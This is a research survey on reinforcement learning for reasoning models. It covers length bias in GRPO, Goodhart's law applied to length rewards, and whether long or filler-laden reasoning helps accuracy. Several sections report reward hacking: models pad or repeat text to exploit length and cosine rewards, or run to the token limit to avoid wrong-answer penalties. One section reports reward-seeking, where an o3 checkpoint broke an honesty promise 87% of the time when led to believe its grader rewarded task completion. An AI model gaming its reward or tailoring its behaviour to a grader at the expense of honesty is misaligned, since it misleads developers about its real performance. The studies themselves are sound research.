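The constant κη reflects the training recipe. For a fixed g, a behaviour in 1% of responses gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than one in half of them, and a behaviour the policy never produces cannot start to spread. But if a yes-or-no feature is the only thing that separates the rewards in a large group, g is larger when the feature is rare, and the factor of 25 falls to 5. Rare decoration is therefore at less of a disadvantage in the uniform groups where λ cancels.

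The Beam team fitted the constant to a single run, then used only the model from before reinforcement learning to predict how much that training would raise various components of the reward. They report that combining frequency with reward advantage let them predict changes in behaviour more accurately than they otherwise could. The tests covered alignment-relevant behaviours, so they support the general mechanism but don't give a rate for step markers or padding.

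*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition and tests it across several training pipelines. The framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait of a model more or less common. Researchers could use it to ask how much of the growth in padding comes from the length bonus and how much from other pressures in the same run.

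### Longer responses without a length reward

Responses can also get longer when λ = 0. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over the responses. If we ignore clipping, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, each token in a response with advantage A and length |o| therefore has weight A/|o| instead of A.

Liu and colleagues pointed out what follows. Take two right and two wrong responses, with one short and one long response in each pair:

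| Response | Advantage | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | 1 | 0.0100 |
| Right, 300 tokens | 1 | 0.0033 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 |
| Wrong, 300 tokens | −1 | −0.0033 |

Training favours shorter responses among right answers and discourages longer responses less among wrong ones. The cosine reward pushes length in the same two directions, but the developer chose that rule, while the effect here comes from an averaging step that looks like a routine detail.

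To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics with only an outcome reward. They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and divides by a constant instead of by response length. Under both methods, responses grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter and its accuracy was comparable. Because Dr. GRPO makes two changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from length normalisation alone.

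The finding matters because many people had seen a sign of emerging reasoning skills in the growing length of responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning without prior supervised fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues accept that such skills may explain some of the growth. They also found the division by response length in all five open-source implementations of PPO they examined, although the formula for PPO, an older algorithm, doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every text has the same length.

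Other researchers have since found parts of the same pattern:

- *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that training on wrong responses contributes significantly to the growth. A form of supervised fine-tuning that used both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than one that used only right responses.
- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones when GRPO trains Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Harder problems could produce the same gap.
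- *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) repeated its experiments on the value of right and wrong samples with the unbiased version of GRPO. The trends in performance stayed the same, which suggests that the bias affects length more than accuracy.

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias has little impact on GRPO training because right and wrong samples contribute about equally to an update. It finds a more pronounced effect in GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The table above partly supports the argument about GRPO. The per-token advantages of the two short responses sum to 0, as do those of the two long ones, so this group exerts no net pressure on average length, though right answers still get shorter and wrong answers longer. For the average to rise, something must upset this balance, such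 as long responses being right more often. Liu and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence about overall length than their derivation.

DAPO, another variant of GRPO, uses a simple fix. It divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token counts the same in a long response as in a short one. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists seven other methods that drop length normalisation.

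### Goodhart's law applied to length

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and these lead to different predictions about a length reward.

Noise in the score is enough to produce the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Suppose the length of a response is the sum of useful working and verbosity, which are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A response that is 200 tokens longer than average then contains, on average, 100 extra tokens of useful working. Selecting for length still increases useful working in this case, but only half as much as it increases length.

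In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy stops tracking quality outside the range where the relation was observed. Lengthening a response from 100 to 400 tokens may add missing steps, but a policy that keeps lengthening its responses eventually reaches the token limit, which cuts off its final answers. A reward that rises with length and then falls, like Xin and colleagues', addresses this if it peaks at the right length.

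The causal variant applies when length and accuracy are correlated but length does not cause accuracy. A model that checks its work writes more and makes fewer mistakes. Rewarding length may encourage checking, but restating the question adds just as much length and takes less skill. Length can therefore correlate strongly with accuracy over its whole range and still be useless as a training target.

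In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals adapts to the measure, as the writers who set out to fool e-rater did. A policy that pads its answers because GRPO reinforced its longer samples is not such an agent, and the other three variants are enough to explain its behaviour.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made an early measurement of how such failures grow with optimisation. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The score from the smaller model kept improving, while the score from the larger model rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the larger model's score with d(α − β log d), where d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and α and β are fitted constants.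 This peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). The work predates the current way of training reasoning models, and its proxies were learned models of preference, so the fitted curves can't predict when a length count will fail as a proxy.

### Drift towards a feature and attention to the grader

Besides padding, a model could learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define a policy as reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents the grader and its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. They note that a model can score consistently well without representing reward at all.

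The two are hard to tell apart by looking at ordinary outputs, so Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on made-up documents that attributed opposite preferences to the grader, then compared how the copies behaved. They did this with checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training.

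In one task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to be honest. After extra fine-tuning on documents describing a grader that rewards task completion, a late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time. When the documents instead described a grader that rewards honesty, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an earlier checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. Both were well below that checkpoint's rate before the extra fine-tuning, probably because both sets of documents made honesty more salient.

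Another set of tests, closer to surface proxies, used documents about features of coding style, such as double quotation marks. The documents described the grader as preferring one style and users or developers as preferring the other. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model followed the grader's preference increasingly often as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two parties other than the grader. Quotation marks don't affect whether code works, so the result suggests that the model had become more responsive to the grader specifically.

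The same method could separate the two explanations for padding. One copy of a model would learn that its grader rewards long reasoning, and the other that it rewards short reasoning. If the model had drifted towards padding out of habit, both copies should pad about equally, while a reward-seeking model should adjust its length to what it learned about its grader. The distinction matters because a repetition penalty might stop a habit of repeating sentences, but a reward-seeking model could switch to whatever scores well under the new rule.

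If training uses a single fixed length bonus, a model has little reason to learn the more general strategy of reward-seeking, or working out what the grader prefers, because padding alone earns the bonus. More varied training may change that, because a habit of writing long responses earns reward only where length is scored, while reward-seeking can earn it in every environment. *Physics of RL* presents a toy mathematical model in which reward-seeking becomes dominant even when it starts out very rare, provided training is diverse enough. Van der Weij and colleagues' framework likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

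It is still unclear how widely the o3 result applies. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, using Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but the effect did not appear. This was a small project by one person on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 finding, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained on verifiable answers learns to attend to its grader.

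## What longer and more structured reasoning goes with in model outputs

Language models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, measured the gap in three models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They used the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, and a set of 500 mostly easier competition problems. The table gives average lengths in tokens:

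| Parameters | AIME accuracy | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on the 500 | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 29% | 6,987 | 13,401 | 84% | 3,792 | 10,485 |
| 7 billion | 52% | 7,634 | 19,420 | 93% | 3,295 | 14,442 |
| 32 billion | 70% | 8,059 | 14,696 | 95% | 3,619 | 10,720 |

On AIME, the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers were 2.5 times as long as its right ones. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B on three datasets, and *MolecularIQ* (2026) finds it in chemistry among the ten best models it tested.

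### Why problem difficulty confuses the comparison

Differences in problem difficulty could produce the gap in these averages even if long reasoning does no harm. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) measured difficulty by how well a group of other models did on each problem. Harder problems tended to have longer solutions, with rank correlations of 0.48 and 0.59 on two sets of competition problems, and this held even among problems the model answered correctly. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 21 kinds of logic puzzle. GPT-5 solved 84% of the trivial puzzles, using an average of 4,154 tokens, and 6% of the hardest, using an average of 19,862.

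An invented example shows how much this can distort the averages. A model answers an easy problem 100 times and a hard problem 100 times:

| Problem | Length in tokens | Responses | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Easy | 2,000 | 20 | 19 | 95% |
| Hard | 5,000 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| Hard | 10,000 | 80 | 24 | 30% |

The longer responses are more accurate on each problem. Yet over all 200 responses, right answers average 3,077 tokens and wrong ones 7,952, because most of the right answers come from the easy problem and most of the wrong ones from the hard problem. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The wrong answers are 2.6 times as long as the right ones, which is close to the ratio for the 7-billion-parameter model on AIME, so the AIME result is compatible with long reasoning helping, hurting or making no difference.

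### Comparing responses to the same problem

A fairer comparison holds the problem fixed. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 responses per question from each of four models and compared the accuracy of the shortest, the longest and a random one. These are the averages over three mathematics competitions:

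| Model | Shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

Hassid and colleagues left out responses that were still reasoning when they reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, so truncation doesn't explain the gap. For every model, the longest responses did clearly worse than random ones. It is less certain that the shortest responses beat random ones, since the competitions have only 90 problems in total. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B's shortest responses were right less often than random ones (66.7% against 72.3%).

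In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) covered more models and problems, collecting 16 responses per question from ten models on 300 competition mathematics questions and 198 graduate-level science questions. They measured how far each response's length and correctness differed from the averages for its question, then correlated the differences. For most models, shorter responses were more often correct on both sets, and this pattern was most consistent on harder mathematics questions. On easier mathematics questions, longer responses from some DeepSeek models were more often correct.

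They also had a language model label each passage as making progress or as reviewing earlier work. For most models, a higher share of review was associated with lower accuracy, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite in mathematics. A model has more to review when its first attempt has gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that checking is harmful.

To find the cause, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet convert each response into a graph of steps and mark the attempts that the response abandoned. A larger share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted wrong answers for all ten models on both sets, more consistently than length or review did. When they sampled 64 responses to each AIME 2025 problem, picking the one with the smallest share gave accuracy about 5 to 13 points higher than picking at random.

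Feng and colleagues treat this selection among finished responses as causal evidence, but a response may contain few dead ends because the model happened to start on the right approach. Their other experiment edits the responses themselves. They took 80 wrong responses from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, cut each one off after an abandoned attempt, and had the model continue eight times. They then repeated this with the abandoned attempt deleted. Deleting the last abandoned attempt in a response raised accuracy from 9.7% to 23.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 16.5% to 27.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Replacing the attempt with a short summary also helped, but less. Dead ends therefore seem to mislead a model even after it has abandoned them. An effect this large probably doesn't carry over to all responses, because the experiment used only ones that had ended in a wrong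 answer, where misleading attempts are likely to be common.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) tested how response length affects accuracy when the approach stays the same. They sampled many responses per question from 25 models and paired a short response with one at least 1.5 times as long that a language model judged to follow the same plan. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but there was almost no relation in the matched pairs. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer response in a pair was 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a set of 500 competition problems, but in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 it was 1.9 points more accurate. On grade-school problems, the longer response was also more accurate for some models without reasoning training, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B.

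Wang and Reid then labelled what the longer response in each pair had added. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer response won than when it lost. Checking was more common when it won, for both the DeepSeek distillations and the independent reasoning models. Wang and Reid's pairs probably exclude most responses that were long because the model tried one plan after another, so the near-zero effect of length is consistent with Feng and colleagues' finding about abandoned attempts.

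### How the best length varies

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When More is Less* that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. They prompted models from the Qwen2.5 family to write 60 solutions to each of a sample of hard competition problems, varying the length as much as possible. The most accurate length was 14 steps for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. Across 100 questions, the small model's best length tended to increase with difficulty, with a correlation of 0.57. For the largest model, solutions of the best length were up to 40 points more accurate than the longest ones. That gap is somewhat inflated because, with only 60 solutions spread over many lengths, some length will look good by chance.

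Their explanation is that splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier but gives the model more chances to go wrong. In their model, the accuracy of a solution with N steps is proportional to:

```
((1 - σ)(1 - E))^N
```

Here σ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, which grows with the size of the whole problem. E is the chance of getting the step's result wrong, which falls as the steps get smaller. Raising N lowers E but also raises the exponent.

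Wu and colleagues tested this on small GPT-2 models that learned to add long lists of numbers, doing one or several additions per step. For sums with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time with 5 steps, 89% with 12 and 68% with 24. If errors are independent, about 99% of individual steps were right in the 5-step and 12-step solutions, and 98% in the 24-step solutions. Smaller steps were no more reliable in this case, so using more of them only added chances for error.

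*Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) finds that the best reasoning length is longer for harder questions and shorter for more capable models. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds that length matters mainly on questions the model solves some of the time, where accuracy peaks at a moderate length.

If accuracy rises and then falls, the correlation between length and accuracy should depend on how much the model already writes. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, provide evidence for this from GPT-OSS-120B, which has three settings for reasoning effort. They sampled 25 responses per question, sorted them into five bins by length and correlated length with the accuracy of each bin:

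| Benchmark | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | −0.17 | −0.68 | −0.76 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.50 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 0.87 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.68 | −0.34 | −0.97 |

Longer responses were more accurate on three of the four benchmarks at low effort, but less accurate on all four at high effort. This change in the correlation's sign is more informative than the exact values, because the model and the questions are the same at every effort level. Correlations over five bin averages are much larger than correlations over individual responses, and sorting by length alone doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

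### Other measures of reasoning effort

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* proposes measuring effort inside the model. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional next-token prediction at every layer. For an easy token, such as the second half of a stock phrase, the prediction settles early. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens whose prediction settles only in roughly the last 15% of layers. Across eight model variants and four benchmarks, the ratio's average correlation with accuracy was 0.69, compared with −0.59 for token count.

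These averages come from the same five-bin method, and comparing responses to the same question gives a more modest result. The researchers sampled 48 responses per AIME 2025 problem from GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort and took a majority vote, which was right 92.7% of the time. Voting with only the half that had the highest deep-thinking ratios, estimated from the first 50 tokens, gave 94.7% with about half the compute. The shortest half gave 87.3% and the longest half 86.7%, so length was almost useless for choosing between responses here.

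*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) introduces TokenProbe, a measure that correlated with accuracy at 0.20 to 0.37 and with token count at −0.23 to −0.42 in five models. The paper interprets this to mean that the extra tokens in long responses are mostly ones the model produced with low confidence.

Berdoz and colleagues measure the structure of a puzzle solution by breaking it into individual claims, checking each claim against the puzzle with a program, and linking it to the claims it follows from. Their efficiency score is high when the links concentrate on the claims needed for the solution. The score had no significant correlation with token count, but responses with higher scores had more accurate claims and made their first error later. The extra length in longer responses was mainly verification. Efficiency was also higher in responses that restated more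 of their earlier claims. In a long puzzle, repeating an intermediate result can place it just before the step that uses it, so a filter that removes all restatement would remove some useful text.

### Reflective words under an outcome reward

If words like "wait" reflect useful checking, they might become more common as a model learns to solve problems, even when the reward ignores them. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 competition problems with a rule-based reward that checked only the answer. Accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 52.0% to 77.4%, but "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively" did not become noticeably more common. The base model already used "recheck" before this training.

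Response length fell early in the run and then grew again, but it never exceeded the base model's, so the growth may not mean that the model was learning to think for longer. As responses grew, the policy's KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ, shrank. The training penalized this divergence, so Yeo and colleagues suspect that the policy was drifting back to the base model's habits. Another group had attributed the early fall to a switch from long answers in code to shorter ones in prose. Yeo and colleagues checked this in their own run and found that the prose answers were longer than the code answers, and that both kinds got shorter.

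Chen, Min and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, with rewards for correct answers and format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 2% to 37%, and words suggesting verification, reflection and correction became more common in its responses. Several differences could explain the contrast with the smaller model. Qwen2.5-32B is more than four times as large, and its training had no penalty for moving away from the base model. The word lists also differed, and theirs included "correct", which also occurs in phrases like "the correct answer is". They also recommend a training prompt that suggests words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and such a prompt can raise the counts by itself.

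A model can become more accurate without writing longer responses. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on programming problems with an outcome reward, its responses became shorter on average as its accuracy improved.

### Whether meaningless tokens can help

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so extra tokens give it more computation before it answers, even if they are only dots. If the model can use that computation, text that looks like padding may help it reach the answer.

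*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that meaningless filler before an answer can, in principle, improve a model's performance. A Llama model with 34 million parameters was trained on 3SUM, the problem of whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, it outperformed versions without dots that had trained for five times as many steps, and its lead grew with the length of the list. Commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler.

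Newer models can benefit from filler text without being trained to use it. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) had models answer without written reasoning and inserted dots, counting or the alphabet between the question and the answer. On questions such as "What is Mozart's age at death plus 93?", filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to 72%. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61% for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2. When DeepSeek V3 had to add the numbers from two facts, its accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained little or nothing from filler.

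The type of filler made little difference, but scrambled sequences worked less well, and filler placed before the question did not help. To confirm that the model used the dots, Brauer and colleagues copied its internal state at those positions from one question into another. With 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the other question in 13% of cases. Filler that Kimi K2.5 wrote itself also helped, with its accuracy on the equations rising from 29% to 39% when it produced 25 dots.

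These results make it harder to define padding by appearance. A row of dots that raises accuracy from 31% to 61% isn't padding for that model and task, although a reader would learn nothing from it. Such dots would also count as useful under the truncation test from Yu and colleagues, since cutting them would make the right answer less likely. However, a length reward would keep increasing as dots were added, even after they had stopped helping, and Brauer and colleagues found that the gains levelled off and then declined at very long lengths.

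Filler also seems to add little once the model has real reasoning to work from. Wang and Reid gave six models a concise solution padded with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Accuracy stayed within 5 points of that with the unpadded solution. The models scored 2 to 25 points higher with a worked explanation of similar length than with the padded solution. Most responses in reasoning training already contain written steps, so this test matches the conditions in which a length reward operates more closely than a test with no written reasoning does.

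### From a correlation to a reward

GRPO compares each response only with others to the same problem, so correlations across problems are a poor guide to what it will reinforce. In the invented example, an outcome reward alone would tend to favour the longer responses on both problems. A developer who saw only the overall averages of 3,077 and 7,952 tokens might add a length penalty and push the model toward shorter responses instead.

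Correlations within problems are more relevant, and they can show whether a proxy is reasonable for a given model. In most of the models that Hassid, Feng and their colleagues studied, length lacks the correlation with accuracy that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy, but for GPT-OSS-120B at low effort, length would meet this requirement on three of four benchmarks. The correlation can also change during training. Wu and colleagues found that optimal solutions are shorter for more capable models, so a target length that suits a model at the start of training may be too long by the end.

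Even a strong correlation within problems doesn't show whether rewarding length would produce more checking or only more restatement, as in the causal variant of Goodhart's law. It is also weak evidence about behaviour that the starting model rarely produces. In Chen, Min and colleagues' run, Qwen2.5-32B's responses started at about 500 tokens, and statistics on those could not have shown whether reasoning several times as long would help.

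## Training runs that reward longer reasoning or reflective words

Rewarding length makes a model write more, but in the main experiments much of the extra text was repetition, or responses grew so long that they reached the token limit before giving an answer. Rewarding words such as "wait" did less damage, possibly because the model could earn that reward so easily.

### Growth without a length bonus

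Yeo and colleagues first trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and nothing for length. Both models had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. During reinforcement learning with PPO, their responses kept growing until they reached the context window's limit of about 16,000 tokens. Accuracy then declined, at times to almost zero.

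The share of responses that overran the window levelled off below 100%. A response that never reaches an answer gets no reward, so the window acts as a length penalty, but only after the model has used the compute to fill it.

### The cosine reward in full

To control this growth, Yeo and colleagues designed the cosine reward around three rules. A right answer should score more than a wrong one, a short right answer more than a long right one, and a long wrong answer more than a short wrong one. With their main settings, the reward for a response of length L is:

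```
R = 1 + (1 + cos(πL/L_max))/2     if the answer is right
R = -5(1 + cos(πL/L_max))         if the answer is wrong
R = -10                           if the response reaches L_max
```

L_max was 14,336 tokens, which gives these values:

| Length in tokens | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3,584 | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 7,168 | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 10,752 | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 14,336 (limit) | −10 | −10 |

Length changes the reward ten times as much for wrong answers as for right ones. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability q, regardless of how much it writes. Extra length lowers its reward by up to 1 point when it is right and raises it by up to 10 points when it is wrong, so padding raises the average reward whenever q is below 10/11 (about 91%), as long as the response stays under the length limit. On average, the reward therefore favors shorter responses only on problems the model nearly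 always solves.

The cosine reward still made Llama-3.1-8B's response length and training accuracy much more stable than the plain outcome reward did, and the model scored higher on the test benchmarks. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the plain outcome reward led to collapse, while the cosine reward with a repetition penalty raised its accuracy on 500 competition problems from 84.0% to 85.9%. The cosine reward also added a 10-point penalty for reaching the length limit, so these comparisons don't show how much of the benefit came from the cosine curve.

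Yeo and colleagues also reversed the rule for right answers, so that a right answer earned from 0 to 10 points, rising with length, and a wrong answer earned 0. Length grew explosively despite a repetition penalty, and test performance suffered because the model became less able to finish within the context window. Only right answers earned the length bonus, but the bonus was so large that it could outweigh a large loss of accuracy. A right answer at 10% of the maximum length earned 0.24, and one at 90% earned 9.76. A model that was right only 5% of the time at the longer length would average 0.49, twice as much as a model that was always right at the shorter one.

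Lowering the reward for right answers while keeping the wrong-answer curve fixed made responses longer. Yeo and colleagues interpret this as learned risk aversion, where the model has to be more confident before it stops and answers if a right answer is worth less compared with the penalty for a wrong one.

### Repetition on hard questions

With enough training, the model started to exploit the cosine reward. On hard questions, it lengthened its reasoning by repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. The word "alternatively", which Yeo and colleagues counted as a sign that the model was trying another approach, became less common. The 10/11 calculation predicts this padding, and predicts that the incentive for it is strongest when accuracy is low. When training accuracy was low, the reward pushed length up more, the model repeated itself more, and stopping the repetition took a stronger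 penalty.

The penalty applies to repeated n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens. It moves through the response one token at a time and checks whether the current run of 40 tokens has occurred before. If it has, each token in the run gets a reward of −0.05. If a model copies a 400-token passage once, every token of the copy belongs to a repeated run, so the penalty totals 20 points, twice the most that a wrong response can gain from its length. As with Swift's three-word version, changing a word in each sentence would usually avoid the penalty.

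Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when deducted once for the whole response. They suggest that the model learns more easily when the feedback shows where the repetition occurred. PPO can use this feedback because it accepts a separate reward for each token. A discount factor γ determines how much of a penalty also counts against earlier tokens. A token n places earlier receives γⁿ of it.

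In the copying example, with γ = 1, every token before the copy receives the full 20-point penalty, including any useful working. With γ = 0.99, the first token of the copy receives a penalty of 4.9 points, and a token 500 places earlier receives 0.03. These figures leave out the baseline that PPO subtracts. Under GRPO, a single deduction would penalize the whole response, because every token gets the same advantage.

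The penalty made responses shorter and improved performance on the test benchmarks. Yeo and colleagues then varied the discount factors for the cosine reward and the penalty separately, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Discount, cosine reward | Discount, repetition penalty | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | | 50.4% | 3.5% | 20.6% | 32.4% |
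| 1 | 1 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9% | 0.2% | 15.6% | 25.5% |

Some discounting of the penalty seems to help, but the gains are modest, and the strongest discount beat no discount on only one of the four benchmarks. Discounting the cosine reward was much more harmful. Early steps that led to a right answer received almost no credit as a result, and the model abandoned its approaches too quickly. Accuracy fell below its starting level in this run, while "alternatively" became more common. The word had become rarer when the model padded by repetition, so neither a rise nor a fall in its frequency is a reliable sign of better reasoning.

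### Five ways to encourage length

Chen, Min and colleagues compared five strategies, two of which change the reward and three of which change the data the model learns from:

| Strategy | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question selection | Train only on questions where right responses are longer on average than wrong ones |
| Response selection | If the longest right response is longer than the shortest wrong one, train on those two |
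| Linear length reward | Add L/L_max to the score for the answer |
| Reflective-word reward | Add min(k, 20)/20, where k counts "however", "but", "wait", "verify" and "alternatively" |
| Overlength masking | Leave truncated responses out of training |

The selection strategies can encourage longer responses without directly rewarding length. Suppose a question has right responses of 1,000, 1,500 and 4,000 tokens and wrong ones of 2,000, 6,000 and 8,000. The right responses are much shorter on average, so question selection would discard the question. Response selection would keep the 4,000-token right response and the 2,000-token wrong one, and the model would learn from a pair in which the longer response is right.

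Overlength masking has a different rationale. Chen and colleagues thought it unfair to count a truncated response as wrong, because it may have been on course for the right answer. But masking also removes the pressure that eventually limited growth in response length in Yeo and colleagues' first runs, because the model is no longer penalized for responses that never end.

All five strategies made responses longer. The linear reward lengthened them most, and masking had a relatively small effect. As length grew, the share of responses that finished within the limit tended to fall. Every strategy except the reflective-word reward hurt accuracy. Chen and colleagues conclude that longer responses result from better reasoning rather than cause it, and that length should increase through the model's own exploration.

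### Why the linear reward failed

The linear reward adds L/L_max to an answer score of 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one. A right response therefore scores at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so padding cannot raise a wrong response's score above a right one's.

The model could still exploit the reward. When every response to a problem is wrong, length alone still ranks them. The reward also makes it attractive not to answer at all. Suppose a model can answer a problem after using a quarter of the limit and is right with probability q. Its expected reward is:

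```
q × 1.25 + (1 - q) × (-0.75) = 2q - 0.75
```

If truncation counts as a wrong answer, the model gets −1 + 1 = 0 for writing until it reaches the limit. When q is below 0.375, this scores higher than answering. Yeo and colleagues' 10-point penalty for reaching the limit removes this incentive, although a wrong response that stops just before the limit still scores close to 0.

Xin and colleagues reproduced the linear reward in their own training setup, which allowed 3,072 tokens per response. Response length surged, and by step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses, which severely reduced accuracy. With a higher limit, the failure would probably have appeared later.

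The researchers saw something similar with their own length curve. When they moved its peak from half the maximum length to the maximum, responses quickly approached the limit and began to be truncated. Only the linear reward checks answers, so the common cause is probably that both rewards keep increasing as responses get longer.

### What the reflective-word result shows

The reflective-word reward left accuracy largely intact, but this is weak evidence that it improved reflection. Chen and colleagues capped the number of rewarded keywords at 20 to stop the model from merely producing them. Each keyword adds 0.05 to the reward, so 20 short words earn the full point. Under the linear reward, a model with a 16,000-token limit would have to write 800 extra tokens to gain as much as it would from one "wait". Even a model that fully exploited the keyword count would therefore have little incentive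 to use up its token limit.

The cap may also have limited the reward's effect on training. *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) counted an average of 113.9 reflective words per AIME 2024 response from a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, using a list that included "wait", "but" and "double check". Most responses from a model like that would earn the full bonus from the start, and a bonus that every response gets has no effect on training. "But" is also so common that its frequency is a poor measure of reflection.

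Chen and colleagues also kept their runs short, at several hundred steps, while Yeo and colleagues' model started repeating itself only after enough training. To compare strategies, Chen and colleagues tracked accuracy, length and the share of completed responses. Those measures can show that the keyword bonus did little harm, but not whether any "wait" led the model to find and correct a mistake.

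Other experiments show that the word "wait" is only weakly linked to correction. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tracked the word through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models which almost never used "wait", accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, while the word stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. OLMo-3 had picked up the word before reinforcement learning, and its frequency rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens during reinforcement learning.

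In the opposite experiment, they also used 512 worked solutions to teach Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "wait", then trained it with GRPO and an outcome reward. The word fell from 7.5 uses per 1,000 tokens to none, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. A control run with a higher token limit gave almost the same result, so pressure to shorten responses doesn't explain why the word disappeared. These runs show that a model can become much more accurate without the word, although it may still check its work in other ways.

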